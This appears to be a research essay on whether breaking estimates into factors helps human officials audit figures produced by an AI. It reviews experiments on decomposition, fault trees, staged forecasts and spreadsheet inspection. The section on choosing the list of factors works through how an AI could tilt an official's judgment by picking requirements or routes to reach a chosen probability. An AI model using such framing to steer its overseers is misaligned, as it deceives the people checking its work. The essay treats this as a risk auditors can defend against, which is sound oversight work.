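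MacGregor and Armstrong offer the story as an example of how hard it is to think about extreme numbers, and the students' answers support this. The median error ratio of the direct estimates was 831.3 in one set of classes and 351.0 in another. People who are that far off can't tell a thousandfold error from the truth by intuition. Their errors may also lean in one direction. In the 1994 experiment, at least three quarters of the direct estimates were too low on the questions about the area of the United States, car accidents and men's trousers. An auditor with the same tendency would think a correct figure was too high and accept an underestimate.

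Only one of the factors from 1975, the number of cards per student, would have exposed the misprint. Students in the decomposed group estimated the population of greater Philadelphia, the share of it in high school, the share of those students who took part and the number of cards each of them sent. If the area had about 5 million people and 7% of them were in high school, there were 350,000 high school students. Each would have had to send 190,000 cards to reach the misprinted total. Writing one card a minute, day and night, would take more than four months.

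Estimating the total from its factors would have been a worse guide. The decomposed estimates in the two sets of classes had median error ratios of 147.8 and 184.7. If those estimates were too low, as seems likely, a typical student would have estimated a few hundred thousand cards and rejected the correct figure of 66.5 million along with the misprint. The correct figure works out to 190 cards per student in the area, which is surprising but possible. So it makes sense to divide a very large total by the number of people involved before judging whether it is plausible. This is only one anecdote, and nobody knows how many readers thought about the number at all.

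### Software projects

Research on software estimation has more practical stakes, and its breakdowns add up tasks instead of multiplying factors. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) had advanced programming students estimate how long they would take, with ranges, for whole projects and for the separate subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outer 1% tails of those ranges, where only about 2% should have fallen. Neither breaking the project into subtasks nor training in estimation widened the ranges, but a procedure that drew out generous upper and lower limits helped. An auditor therefore can't assume that a range is wide enough because it comes with a detailed list of parts.

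Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, reports that breaking down the estimate improved students' accuracy in one of Connolly and Dean's experiments but not in the other. He also cites a study by Moløkken in which professionals who added up estimates of the parts were more over-optimistic than those who estimated the whole.

Jørgensen's own study used seven teams at a large consultancy in Norway. Each team estimated one real project by adding up its activities and another as a whole. The projects had taken 1,340 and 766 work-hours. Average errors were 23% and 31% when teams added up the activities, and 45% and 55% when they judged the whole. But the two teams that remembered similar projects and how long they had taken were off by only 12% when they judged the whole. Teams were equally overconfident with both methods. On average, they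 gave their ranges an 86% chance of containing the true effort, but only 43% of the ranges did.

This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from seven teams and two projects, with no significance tests. The teams were also used to estimating by adding up activities, and Jørgensen gave them about 90 minutes for that method and about 60 for the other.

One of the discussions Jørgensen recorded shows how a factor can help someone check an estimate. A project leader suggested 40 hours for a piece of programming. A developer objected that each of the eight screens would need a day or two. The leader multiplied 14 hours by eight, got 112, and proposed 100, which the developer accepted. By considering the time per screen, the developer had found a reason to reject a figure well under half the final one. But neither mentioned an earlier project to support the 14 hours, so a later reader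 of the estimate would have had nothing to check that number against.

### Tested accuracy and the audit trail

Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) reviewed 25 years of research in *Judgmental forecasting* and found that only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group who forecast the whole (the passage is reproduced in the blog post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*). Some of these comparisons favoured decomposition. In one, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. Many other proposals to use decomposition rested on an "act of faith" that smaller judgments must be better, or on the fact that a breakdown leaves an audit trail that gives the forecaster a defensible rationale. The review also cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition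 can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people tire.

The official wants an audit trail from an AI. A rationale is useful to an auditor only if the auditor can find mistakes in it, which a comparison of forecast accuracy doesn't measure. A rationale that is easy to defend may not meet that standard, since it is useful to the forecaster whether or not the forecast is accurate.

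*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments that used related events to split business students' probability judgments into conditional probabilities. Across 32 general knowledge questions, the recombined answers were more accurate than direct ones and more consistent when the students retook the questionnaire. Critics have separately objected to forecasts that multiply probabilities across a long series of stages.

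### The extra-effort objection

A commenter on the blog post raises a problem with nearly all of these experiments. People who estimate six factors think about the question for longer than people who write down one number, so the benefit might come from the extra thinking rather than the factors.

If breaking an estimate into factors helps only because it makes the estimator work harder, an official auditing an AI gets none of that benefit from reading a list the AI has already filled in. The official might still get it by writing down their own values for the factors.

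The 1975 experiment fits the view that effort explains part of the gain from decomposition. Armstrong and colleagues told one set of students to use the full 15 minutes. The median error ratios of these students' direct estimates were about half those of the previous set or lower on film (5.1 against 10.2), tobacco (9.0 against 18.0) and the contest cards (351.0 against 831.3). The decomposed group was still more accurate on all three, but by a smaller margin. The comparison is rough because the two sets also differed in the wording and order of the questions and in whether there was a prize.

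Effort doesn't easily explain the losses. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, the people who worked with factors answered only half as many questions because each one took longer. Despite the extra time, the error ratio for their estimates of Argentine immigrants rose almost tenfold, so the content of the breakdown must matter too. *Structuring knowledge retrieval* also suggests this. It compared five levels of help, and even the people who only listed components had to think about what the quantity consists of. Those with more structure generally did better, though they also had more to do.

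### Experiments since 2020

Recent tests are few, and some use Fermi's name for other methods. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) had 285 people twice estimate facts about animals, such as a red fox's lifespan. The "Fermian" group thought of two similar animals and used them to adjust their answer. Averaging the two estimates tended to help, but no one multiplied any factors, so the study is at most loosely related to the earlier experiments.

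Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, come much closer. They put groups of four people in Argentina into online chatrooms and gave them five minutes to agree on an answer to each question. In the first study, the 125 groups could work however they liked. Trained raters read the conversations, and groups that relied more on breaking the question into parts made somewhat smaller errors (correlation −0.20).

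The second study was a randomised experiment with 60 groups. Half were assigned to divide the question into smaller estimates and compute the answer, and half to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that divided the question had smaller errors (p = 0.039). The effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also discarded estimates far from the rest. This is normal in such research, but in the older experiments most of the benefit came from reducing very large errors.

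This is the best available answer to the extra-effort objection, because both kinds of group had the same five minutes, and in the first study longer conversations did not reliably lead to more accurate estimates. The answer is incomplete, since people can work harder within the same time. The comparison is also between two ways of holding a discussion, neither of which is quite the same as one person guessing alone.

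In a third study, 160 people used the method, half in groups and half alone, and those in groups made smaller errors. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suspected that group members were correcting one another's factors. They counted phrases such as "too much" and "too little", and found that groups used more of them and that errors were lower where the phrases were common. This count is about as close as the research comes to measuring auditing. But in the second study, the groups that broke the question down did not use noticeably more of these phrases than the groups that combined guesses. If listing factors prompts people to challenge each other's numbers, one would expect the groups that listed factors to have used more.

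The paper also shows, presumably by accident, how factors can help readers audit an estimate. To illustrate the method, it imagines a group estimating the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. The group compares the monument to a 20-storey building, allows 15 steps per floor and concludes that there are about 250, although 20 × 15 is 300. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because the paper gives both factors, since 250 looks like a good estimate next to the true number, 206.

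### Judging a figure that someone else supplies

In these experiments, people who worked from factors were often still far from the truth. In the 1994 experiment, their average error ratios for *TV Guide*, shoes, trousers and wheat ranged from about 7 to 16. The official in the bicycle example could rebuild the total to within a factor of about 2, but someone whose rebuilt total is typically wrong by a factor of 7 cannot tell whether an AI's estimate is double the true value. The participants had to rely on memory, though. An official can look up the population and perhaps some of the other factors, which should make the rebuilt total more accurate.

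The accuracy results also don't measure how well people compare their own estimate with a figure they are given. A person can produce a better estimate from factors and still fail to notice, or act on, its disagreement with that figure. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) studied this task directly in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*. They asked people about facts they were unlikely to know, gave them a wrong answer to each question, and had them decide whether it was too high or too low. On the first four questions, people were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After tutorials on breaking a quantity into facts they knew or could estimate, they wrote out a breakdown for each of four more questions. Most of them learned to do it, but their accuracy rose only to 69%, a marginally significant gain that the report calls "unimpressive in size".

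These people's task was easier than an audit because they knew every answer was wrong and only had to pick the direction of the error, but harder because they saw only a figure, without its source's factors to compare with their own. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that a mistaken belief about one fact in a breakdown could seriously bias the result, as the survey of cycling clubs did in the bicycle example.

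## How the list of factors changes the answer in fault trees and staged forecasts

The choice of factors can change an estimate before anyone assigns numbers to them, even when everyone involved is honest. People given a ready-made breakdown usually accept its list of factors. The clearest evidence that the list matters comes from experiments with fault trees for a car that won't start. Forecasters have had a related debate since 2016 about predictions that multiply the probabilities of several stages.

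### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, with more specific causes under each branch. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. Its seven main branches were the battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Some saw the whole tree, and others saw it without the starting system, ignition system and vandalism branches.

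A broken starter motor stops a car whether or not the diagram has a branch for it, so people with the short tree should have moved the probability of the three omitted branches to "all other problems". The group with the full tree gave those three branches a combined probability of 0.390 and gave "all other problems" 0.078. In the short tree, "all other problems" should therefore have received 0.468, but it received 0.140. Only about a sixth of the omitted branches' probability went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the remaining branches.

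Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have.

The people in this experiment were somewhat like auditors, because someone else had written their list. But nobody asked them to look for gaps, and the list had no numbers to check. The 0.468 figure also comes from the other group's guesses, not from repair records. The experiment therefore measured how much people's probabilities depend on the list, but not which list gives better probabilities or how often people spot a missing branch when they try.

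### Why people overlook missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and may not think of one that isn't in front of them. The second is ambiguity, meaning that people may put a cause on the wrong branch. For example, someone may count a faulty ignition switch under the battery because both are electrical. The third is credibility, meaning that readers may assume whoever drew the tree included everything important, and conclude that other problems must be rare. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the accompanying story was and separately observed which causes people came up with.

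Availability and ambiguity could each explain the mechanics' smaller error. A mechanic can think of more causes than most drivers can, and also knows better which branch each cause belongs to.

Auditors need different precautions for the different explanations. If the official in the bicycle example never thinks of hire bicycles, clearer definitions of the four listed factors won't help, but a colleague's list might. If the official thinks of them but assumes that "bicycles per person" already includes them, a definition would settle whether it does. An official who trusts the list because it looks thorough needs some reason to doubt it. Judges of arguments have a similar problem when nobody shows them some of the evidence.

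### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true, when exactly one of A and B must be, is

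P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone is judging whether a new tram line will open late. If "late" has a support of 4 and "on time" has a support of 6, the judged probability is 4/10, or 40%. If the question instead mentions a late opening "because of a strike, a lawsuit, a bankrupt supplier or anything else", the support for "late" might rise to 9 and the judged probability to 9/15, or 60%, though the event is the same. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Unpacking "on time" instead would make a late opening seem less likely.

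People judge it more likely that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes". Perhaps they take the mention of heart disease as a hint that it matters. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to take the digit as a hint about family size, yet the percentages for the different digits added up to more than 100%. So warning an auditor that the AI had its own reasons for mentioning something may not remove the effect.

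The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, although it was still large in the fault-tree experiment, where people were asked about 100 cases. The theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

Unpacking can inform a judgment, as when the longer question reminds someone of lawsuits they had forgotten. But the probability rises in the same way whether the list corrects an oversight or creates a bias, so an auditor can't tell from the rise alone which has happened.

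### Six stages for Donald Trump

In a staged forecast, the factors are the probabilities of events that must all happen for an outcome to occur. In August 2015, Nate Silver of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a staged forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists his six stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives 1.56%, which rounds to Silver's published figure of 2%.

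Silver raised his estimate slowly. In early January 2016, he still put Trump's odds at 12% or 13%, as Fortune (2016) reported after Trump had won. "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake," Silver wrote in a postmortem quoted in Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*.

One surprising result can't show that the 2% estimate was wrong, since events that unlikely sometimes happen. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* calls the six stages a wrong path but allows that Trump might still have been a passing fad in the summer of 2015. Silver's estimates for the later stages are easier to criticise. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and Silver's numbers implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put that chance at about 74%.

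### Ten requirements for transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a longer forecast of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an essay contest. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative" AGI, and they estimated the probability of meeting each requirement for it, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

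| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| A massive increase in chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
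| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.3996%, which matches their published 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, at least 25 times that estimate. The outcome won't be known for years.

A table like this makes the reasoning easy to follow and individual numbers easy to dispute, but correcting one number changes the total little. If a critic showed that running costs below $25 were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%. Removing robots from the list would raise it to 0.67%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rightly regard the low result as robust to reasonable disagreement about individual parameters. Some of that robustness comes from having ten factors, since nine remain whenever a critic corrects one. They acknowledge that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost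 fated to produce low odds".

### The multiple-stage objection

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post about Silver's forecast, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can use this method to make almost anything look improbable. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a retitled version of the blog post on the evidence for decomposition, lists the writer Gwern Branwen (2019) among others who think the method consistently gives answers that are too low.

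Yudkowsky mainly objects that forecasters treat the stages as independent. Each probability after the first should assume that the earlier stages succeeded, because their success is evidence about the later ones. For example, a candidate who has survived scrutiny and won early votes is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster in August 2015 sees a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is a fad, who passes each with probability 0.4. Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, as in Silver's forecast. But each stage that Trump passes makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate.

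| Stage | Taken alone | Given that he passed the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heightened scrutiny | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Winnowing | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Delegate accumulation | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Endgame | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

The same beliefs therefore imply a chance of 11%, seven times as high. Trump would also have a 72% chance of passing the last two stages once he had passed the first four, which is close to the market's figure. Other inputs would fit about as well, so the model doesn't prove that this was Silver's mistake, but it does show that an auditor could accept "about 50%" for each stage in isolation and still approve a total that is far too low.

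People may know the rule and still fail to follow it. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds less when they only imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast shows how demanding this kind of imagining is. They gave the first four requirements a combined probability of 2.3%, so to estimate the fifth, they had to picture a world they considered very unlikely and ask how many chips and power plants would be built there.

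They say they did this, and some of their numbers support the claim. They assumed that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also thought such a world would face more danger from war and regulation, because governments would feel threatened and people would fear for their jobs. Conditioning can therefore lower a later factor as well as raise it.

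The objection also concerns people's reluctance to give probabilities near 1. If an event has a 50% chance and a forecaster splits it into ten stages, the stages must average about 0.93. A forecaster who thinks no stage can responsibly be put above 0.8 will get at most 11%, so caution about each stage produces an extreme claim about the whole. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially prone to this error. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten factors would have to average 0.79 to multiply to the judges' 10%, and 0.92 to multiply to 45%. Their actual average (the geometric mean) is 0.58.

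Finally, a forecaster may list one route to an outcome and forget the others. In the earlier coffee-cup example, the chance of a ban through the city council was 0.25. If a national law had an independent 0.2 chance of banning the cups, the true chance of a ban would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. Yudkowsky didn't think other routes had played a critical role in Silver's forecast. The Arbital version does use the forecast as an example of this mistake, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, but that looks more like a stage that turned out to be easy than a separate route.

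Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their requirements are generic enough to cover many routes. But they assume that the AI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips, and they spend many pages defending that assumption. Whether robots are required depends on the contest's definition, and an auditor considering a less demanding kind of AI should remove robots from the list.

### What the defenders say

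Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier stages. If a staged forecast is wrong, at least one of the numbers is wrong or one of the stages is unnecessary. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the word "fallacy" lets critics dismiss a forecast without identifying the error.

Yudkowsky's other example was software engineer Jeff Kaufman's model of whether cryonics, freezing people after death to revive them later, will work. The model had about 30 probabilities, and Yudkowsky called it ridiculous and egregious. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that such models force people to think through the steps and help them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go too smoothly. He also thought two examples were too few to establish a fallacy. Kaufman had worded each question to assume that all previous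 steps had succeeded, so the charge that he multiplied unconditional probabilities seems unfair.

A commenter who partly sided with Yudkowsky argued that success at the early steps should change the estimates for later ones. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Making such adjustments across 30 questions is very hard. Another commenter disagreed mainly with the probabilities for "other" things going wrong, the same kind of category that people misjudged in the fault-tree experiments. Kaufman had already made a revised model that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed and cut most of the probability from "other".

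Staged forecasts also have everyday uses. Kaufman mentions conversion funnels, in which a business multiplies the share of people who continue at each step towards a purchase. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* gives the example of the football World Cup, where a team's chance of winning depends on its chance of winning each game. The method suits these cases unusually well because, unlike with transformative AI, the steps are known in advance and past data can supply the numbers. A team that loses a knockout game also can't take another route to the final, whereas transformative AI could still arrive by another route if one step failed.

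Another commenter recalled top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, using staged estimates all the time. This is some evidence for the method, but skilled forecasters may succeed with it because they adjust any result that looks wrong. Nobody in the dispute cites an experiment that compares multiplied probabilities with direct ones for such yes-or-no events. The retitled blog post estimates that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts for such a test in under six hours. The earlier experiments on decomposition don't settle the question either, because they mostly tested estimates of quantities.

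### Choosing the list to get the answer

Listing more ways an event can happen tends to raise its judged probability (the fault-tree effect), while listing more things it requires tends to lower it (the basis of the multiple-stage objection). An AI can therefore steer its estimate toward a particular answer by choosing which kind of list to lengthen.

An AI could make a cup ban seem unlikely to an official by naming six requirements, such as a draft law, a committee vote and a budget for inspectors, and giving each a probability of 0.8 given the ones before. The product is 26%. To make a ban seem likely, it could name four routes, such as a council vote, a referendum, a regional rule and a national law. If it gives each an independent chance of 0.2, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. An official with no strong view about any of these numbers could approve either list.

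A fault tree and a staged forecast can contain the same items, since each unmet requirement is a way to fail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' last five factors are the probabilities that regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions don't stop transformative AGI. Together they imply a 62% chance that at least one of the five does. Someone asked only whether "something" will derail it might give a lower number, as support theory predicts, but the theory doesn't show which number is better.

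An auditor can test whether the length of the list is affecting the answer by merging some factors and estimating the merged factors again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe their ten-step forecast as "approximately seven" events, combining war, pandemics and depressions into one and regulation and AI-caused delay into another. Merging doesn't change the answer for someone whose probabilities are consistent. But a reader who feels that 0.7 is about right for any uncertain step gets 8.2% from seven steps and 2.8% from ten. If an auditor's answer changes that much when the list gets shorter, it depends more on the number of steps than on what the auditor knows.

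To find items missing from an AI's list, it makes sense for people to write their own before reading it. The fault-tree results suggest that people struggle to think beyond a list once they have seen it, though the experiments described here did not test whether writing one first helps.

A second breakdown should start from different information, as the count by bicycle shops did. For Trump, it could have started from the record of earlier primaries. The Princeton Election Consortium's *The Second Phase of Realignment* reports that, at a similar point in the race, eventual nominees had been first in the polls six times, second four times, and third and fourth once each. Before the Republican debate of January 14, 2016, Trump was first nationally and in New Hampshire and second in Iowa. Taken at face value, the record gives a poll leader about a one-half chance of the nomination, while Silver's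 estimate for Trump was still 12% or 13%.

The record covered only twelve cases, and the Consortium noted that when the leader's margin was small, the candidate in second place had won slightly more often. The record was therefore too thin to show that one half was right, but it could show that the low figure depended heavily on the choice of breakdown, which would have been a good reason to recheck the six stages. An official can also ask an AI for a second breakdown, but the official should choose the starting point, because an AI that picked its first list to get a low answer can pick the second for the same reason.

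## How many errors people find when they inspect spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is a decomposed estimate with all its numbers and formulas visible. The AI could put the bicycle estimate in one, with a row for each factor and a formula that multiplies them. Since the 1990s, researchers have planted errors in spreadsheets, asked people to look for them and counted how many they found. These experiments measure checkability, which the experiments on estimating did not. But the participants knew they were looking for mistakes, and most of the mistakes were in the formulas. In an AI's estimate, the formula is often a simple product, and the doubtful part is the value of each factor.

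### Half to three-quarters of the planted errors

Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two errors. The researchers considered the errors simple and conspicuous, but people found about 55% of them on average. The accountants were better at finding accounting errors. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors.

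In a follow-up experiment, *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), 113 MBA students looked for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Some could see the formulas, while others saw only the resulting numbers. Overall, the students found about half the errors, and seeing the formulas made no discernible difference. Students with a printed copy found more errors than those at a screen, but took longer. One group's printout showed each formula directly under its result. This didn't help them find errors, though they seemed to flag fewer correct cells as wrong.

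This result suggests that showing the working is not enough. But the students without formulas still saw a number in every cell, which is much like seeing a list of factors. A test of decomposed against direct estimates would need a group that saw only the final figure.

Inspectors find more errors when they can't stop early. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports that 60 undergraduates, working alone for a required 45 minutes, found 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) adds that another group, who could stop when they felt they had done all they could, took 32 minutes on average and found 52%. If the groups were otherwise alike, the extra 13 minutes led inspectors to find another 11% of the errors, or nearly one in eight.

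Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, asked people to correct errors as well as find them, which is a harder task. The workbook had 42 errors in three sheets covering payroll, office expenses and projections. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58% in 36 minutes. Software recorded which cells each person looked at. People who looked at more cells corrected more errors, and this accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors each person corrected.

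People sometimes looked at a cell and still missed the error in it. One formula compared spending with a limit of 7,000, although the instructions on the spreadsheet made clear that the limit was 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked the cell exactly twice, but only 38% of them corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. None of the professionals who missed the error on the first visit corrected it on the second.

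Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% fixed this error, and another 46% noticed it but made a wrong correction. Both groups could count as successes if an auditor only has to notice an error and send the estimate back to the AI.

### Slips, faulty logic and omissions

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) sorts errors into three types. A mechanical error is a slip such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong method of calculation. An omission leaves out something that belongs in the model. Inspectors find close to 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas. They find a far smaller share of mechanical errors in long formulas, and of logic errors and omissions. A product of four factors is a short formula, so people should be fairly good at catching mechanical errors in one.

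Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reproduce more detailed results from a 2004 study by Warren Anderson. He planted 15 errors and recruited 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience. They found only 37%, and the rate varied enormously with the kind of error. These are nine of the 15:

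| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula omits a variable | 58% |
| A formula uses the wrong range of cells | 57% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25 | 55% |
| A formula covers only part of the range it should | 52% |
| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| A number in the data is mistyped | 32% |
| A formula sums values that it shouldn't | 17% |
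| A number is stored as text | 15% |
| A date has the Y2K problem | 2% |

Of these errors, the mistyped number is the most like a wrong factor in an AI's estimate, and two-thirds of the inspectors missed it. A wrong number in a cell looks like any other number unless the reader knows roughly what it should be.

The omission at the top of the table is surprising. It probably ranks there because it left a trace, since an inspector can read a formula and see that it ignores something it should use. The bicycle estimate, by contrast, had no cell for the hire bicycles it left out. Aurigemma and Panko point out that Anderson's spreadsheet had few errors of that sort, and few that required knowledge of the subject. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. AI checkers are bad at this too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*,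 planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because people who invent errors tend to choose simple ones. So Aurigemma and Panko had students inspect spreadsheets in which earlier students had made their own mistakes. They did about as well as inspectors in the experiments with planted errors, which makes the earlier figures more believable. However, the spreadsheets came from a class exercise with one right answer, unlike an AI's estimate of an unknown quantity.

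None of these experiments tested deliberate distortion, and someone who wanted to tilt a spreadsheet would avoid the typing slips that people catch.

### Second inspectors and overconfidence

After working alone, the students in Panko's 1999 experiment met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83% of the errors. In the meetings, the groups only pooled errors that members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had reported. If students had missed errors independently, three who each found 63% would together have found 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer because some errors are hard for almost everyone to find. Bishop and McDaid got a similar result by combining the answers of every possible trio of their students. The average trio would have corrected 81% of the errors, compared with 93% if the misses had been independent.

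A second or third auditor is still worth having. The groups improved most over individuals on the errors that were hardest to find alone. But since the groups found no new errors when they met, the auditors could work separately and then compare their findings.

Panko also reports that the students were overconfident when they inspected alone. The clearest figures on this come from people who had built spreadsheets rather than inspected them. In one experiment Panko describes, the builders' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% had made one. When he later asked the class who thought they were among the 14% who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

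An inspector has even less information, because someone who finds five errors out of eight has no sign that three remain. Panko thinks that people who find a few errors conclude that they are good at finding them, while people who find none conclude that there are none. He is especially critical of looking over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this a good way to begin but finds no evidence that it catches even the most serious errors. So an official who checks whether an AI's total is believable, as recommended in the bicycle example, should treat that as only the first check.

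Software testers can estimate how many errors remain by having one person plant errors and another look for them, an approach that Aurigemma and Panko trace to a 1972 method. Suppose a colleague changes ten numbers in a long AI-written spreadsheet, and an official finds six of them, along with three errors that the colleague didn't plant. If the AI's own errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the official has found about 60% of them, so the AI made about five and about two remain. If the AI's errors are harder to find, more than two remain.

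According to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), every study since the 1980s has found that people rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper on public debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies. It put average growth since the Second World War at −0.1% a year for countries with public debt above 90% of GDP. Advocates of austerity in the United States and Europe cited the paper. *How not to Excel* (2013) reports that other researchers tried to reproduce the result and couldn't.

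Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts also failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results. They then asked for the working spreadsheet, which Reinhart and Rogoff shared, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2013). One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. Reinhart and Rogoff confirmed in *Errata* (2013) that this left out the first five countries alphabetically. Anderson planted the same kind of error, a formula that covers only part of its range, and about half of his inspectors found it. Readers of the published paper could not have found the error because the paper gave the average without the formula.

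After making all their corrections, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put average growth in the high-debt countries at 2.2%, which is 2.3 percentage points above the published figure of −0.1%. The famous formula error accounts for only 0.3 points of that gap, according to a passage from their critique quoted by AlterNet (2014). Correcting the formula alone would have raised the average to about 0.2%.

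The rest of the gap comes mainly from two choices by Reinhart and Rogoff. The first was which data to include. Herndon and colleagues accuse them of selectively excluding available data, and the account published by the World Economic Forum describes the missing data as years of high debt and average growth. The second was how to weight the countries. In an invented example, one country has high debt for 19 years and grows by 2% in each, while another has high debt for one year and shrinks by 8%. Average growth is −3% if the two countries count equally and 1.5% if each year counts equally. An economist can defend either method, and nobody can tell from the spreadsheet which is right.

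Rogoff (2013) admitted the formula error but accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission in their other claims. The two sides agreed about the error that anyone could verify by reading the formula, but disagreed about the choices that had affected the result most. Similarly, an official could fix every slip in an AI's spreadsheet without changing the main reason for a high or low total.

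The case also shows how rebuilding an estimate and inspecting it can work together. As in the bicycle example, Herndon, Ash and Pollin learned only that something was wrong when they rebuilt the figure, and they then used the spreadsheet to find the cause. This is consistent with the experiment in which formulas made no difference, because those students had no result of their own to compare with the spreadsheet's, and so no particular reason to suspect any cell.

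### Spreadsheets and analyses written by AI

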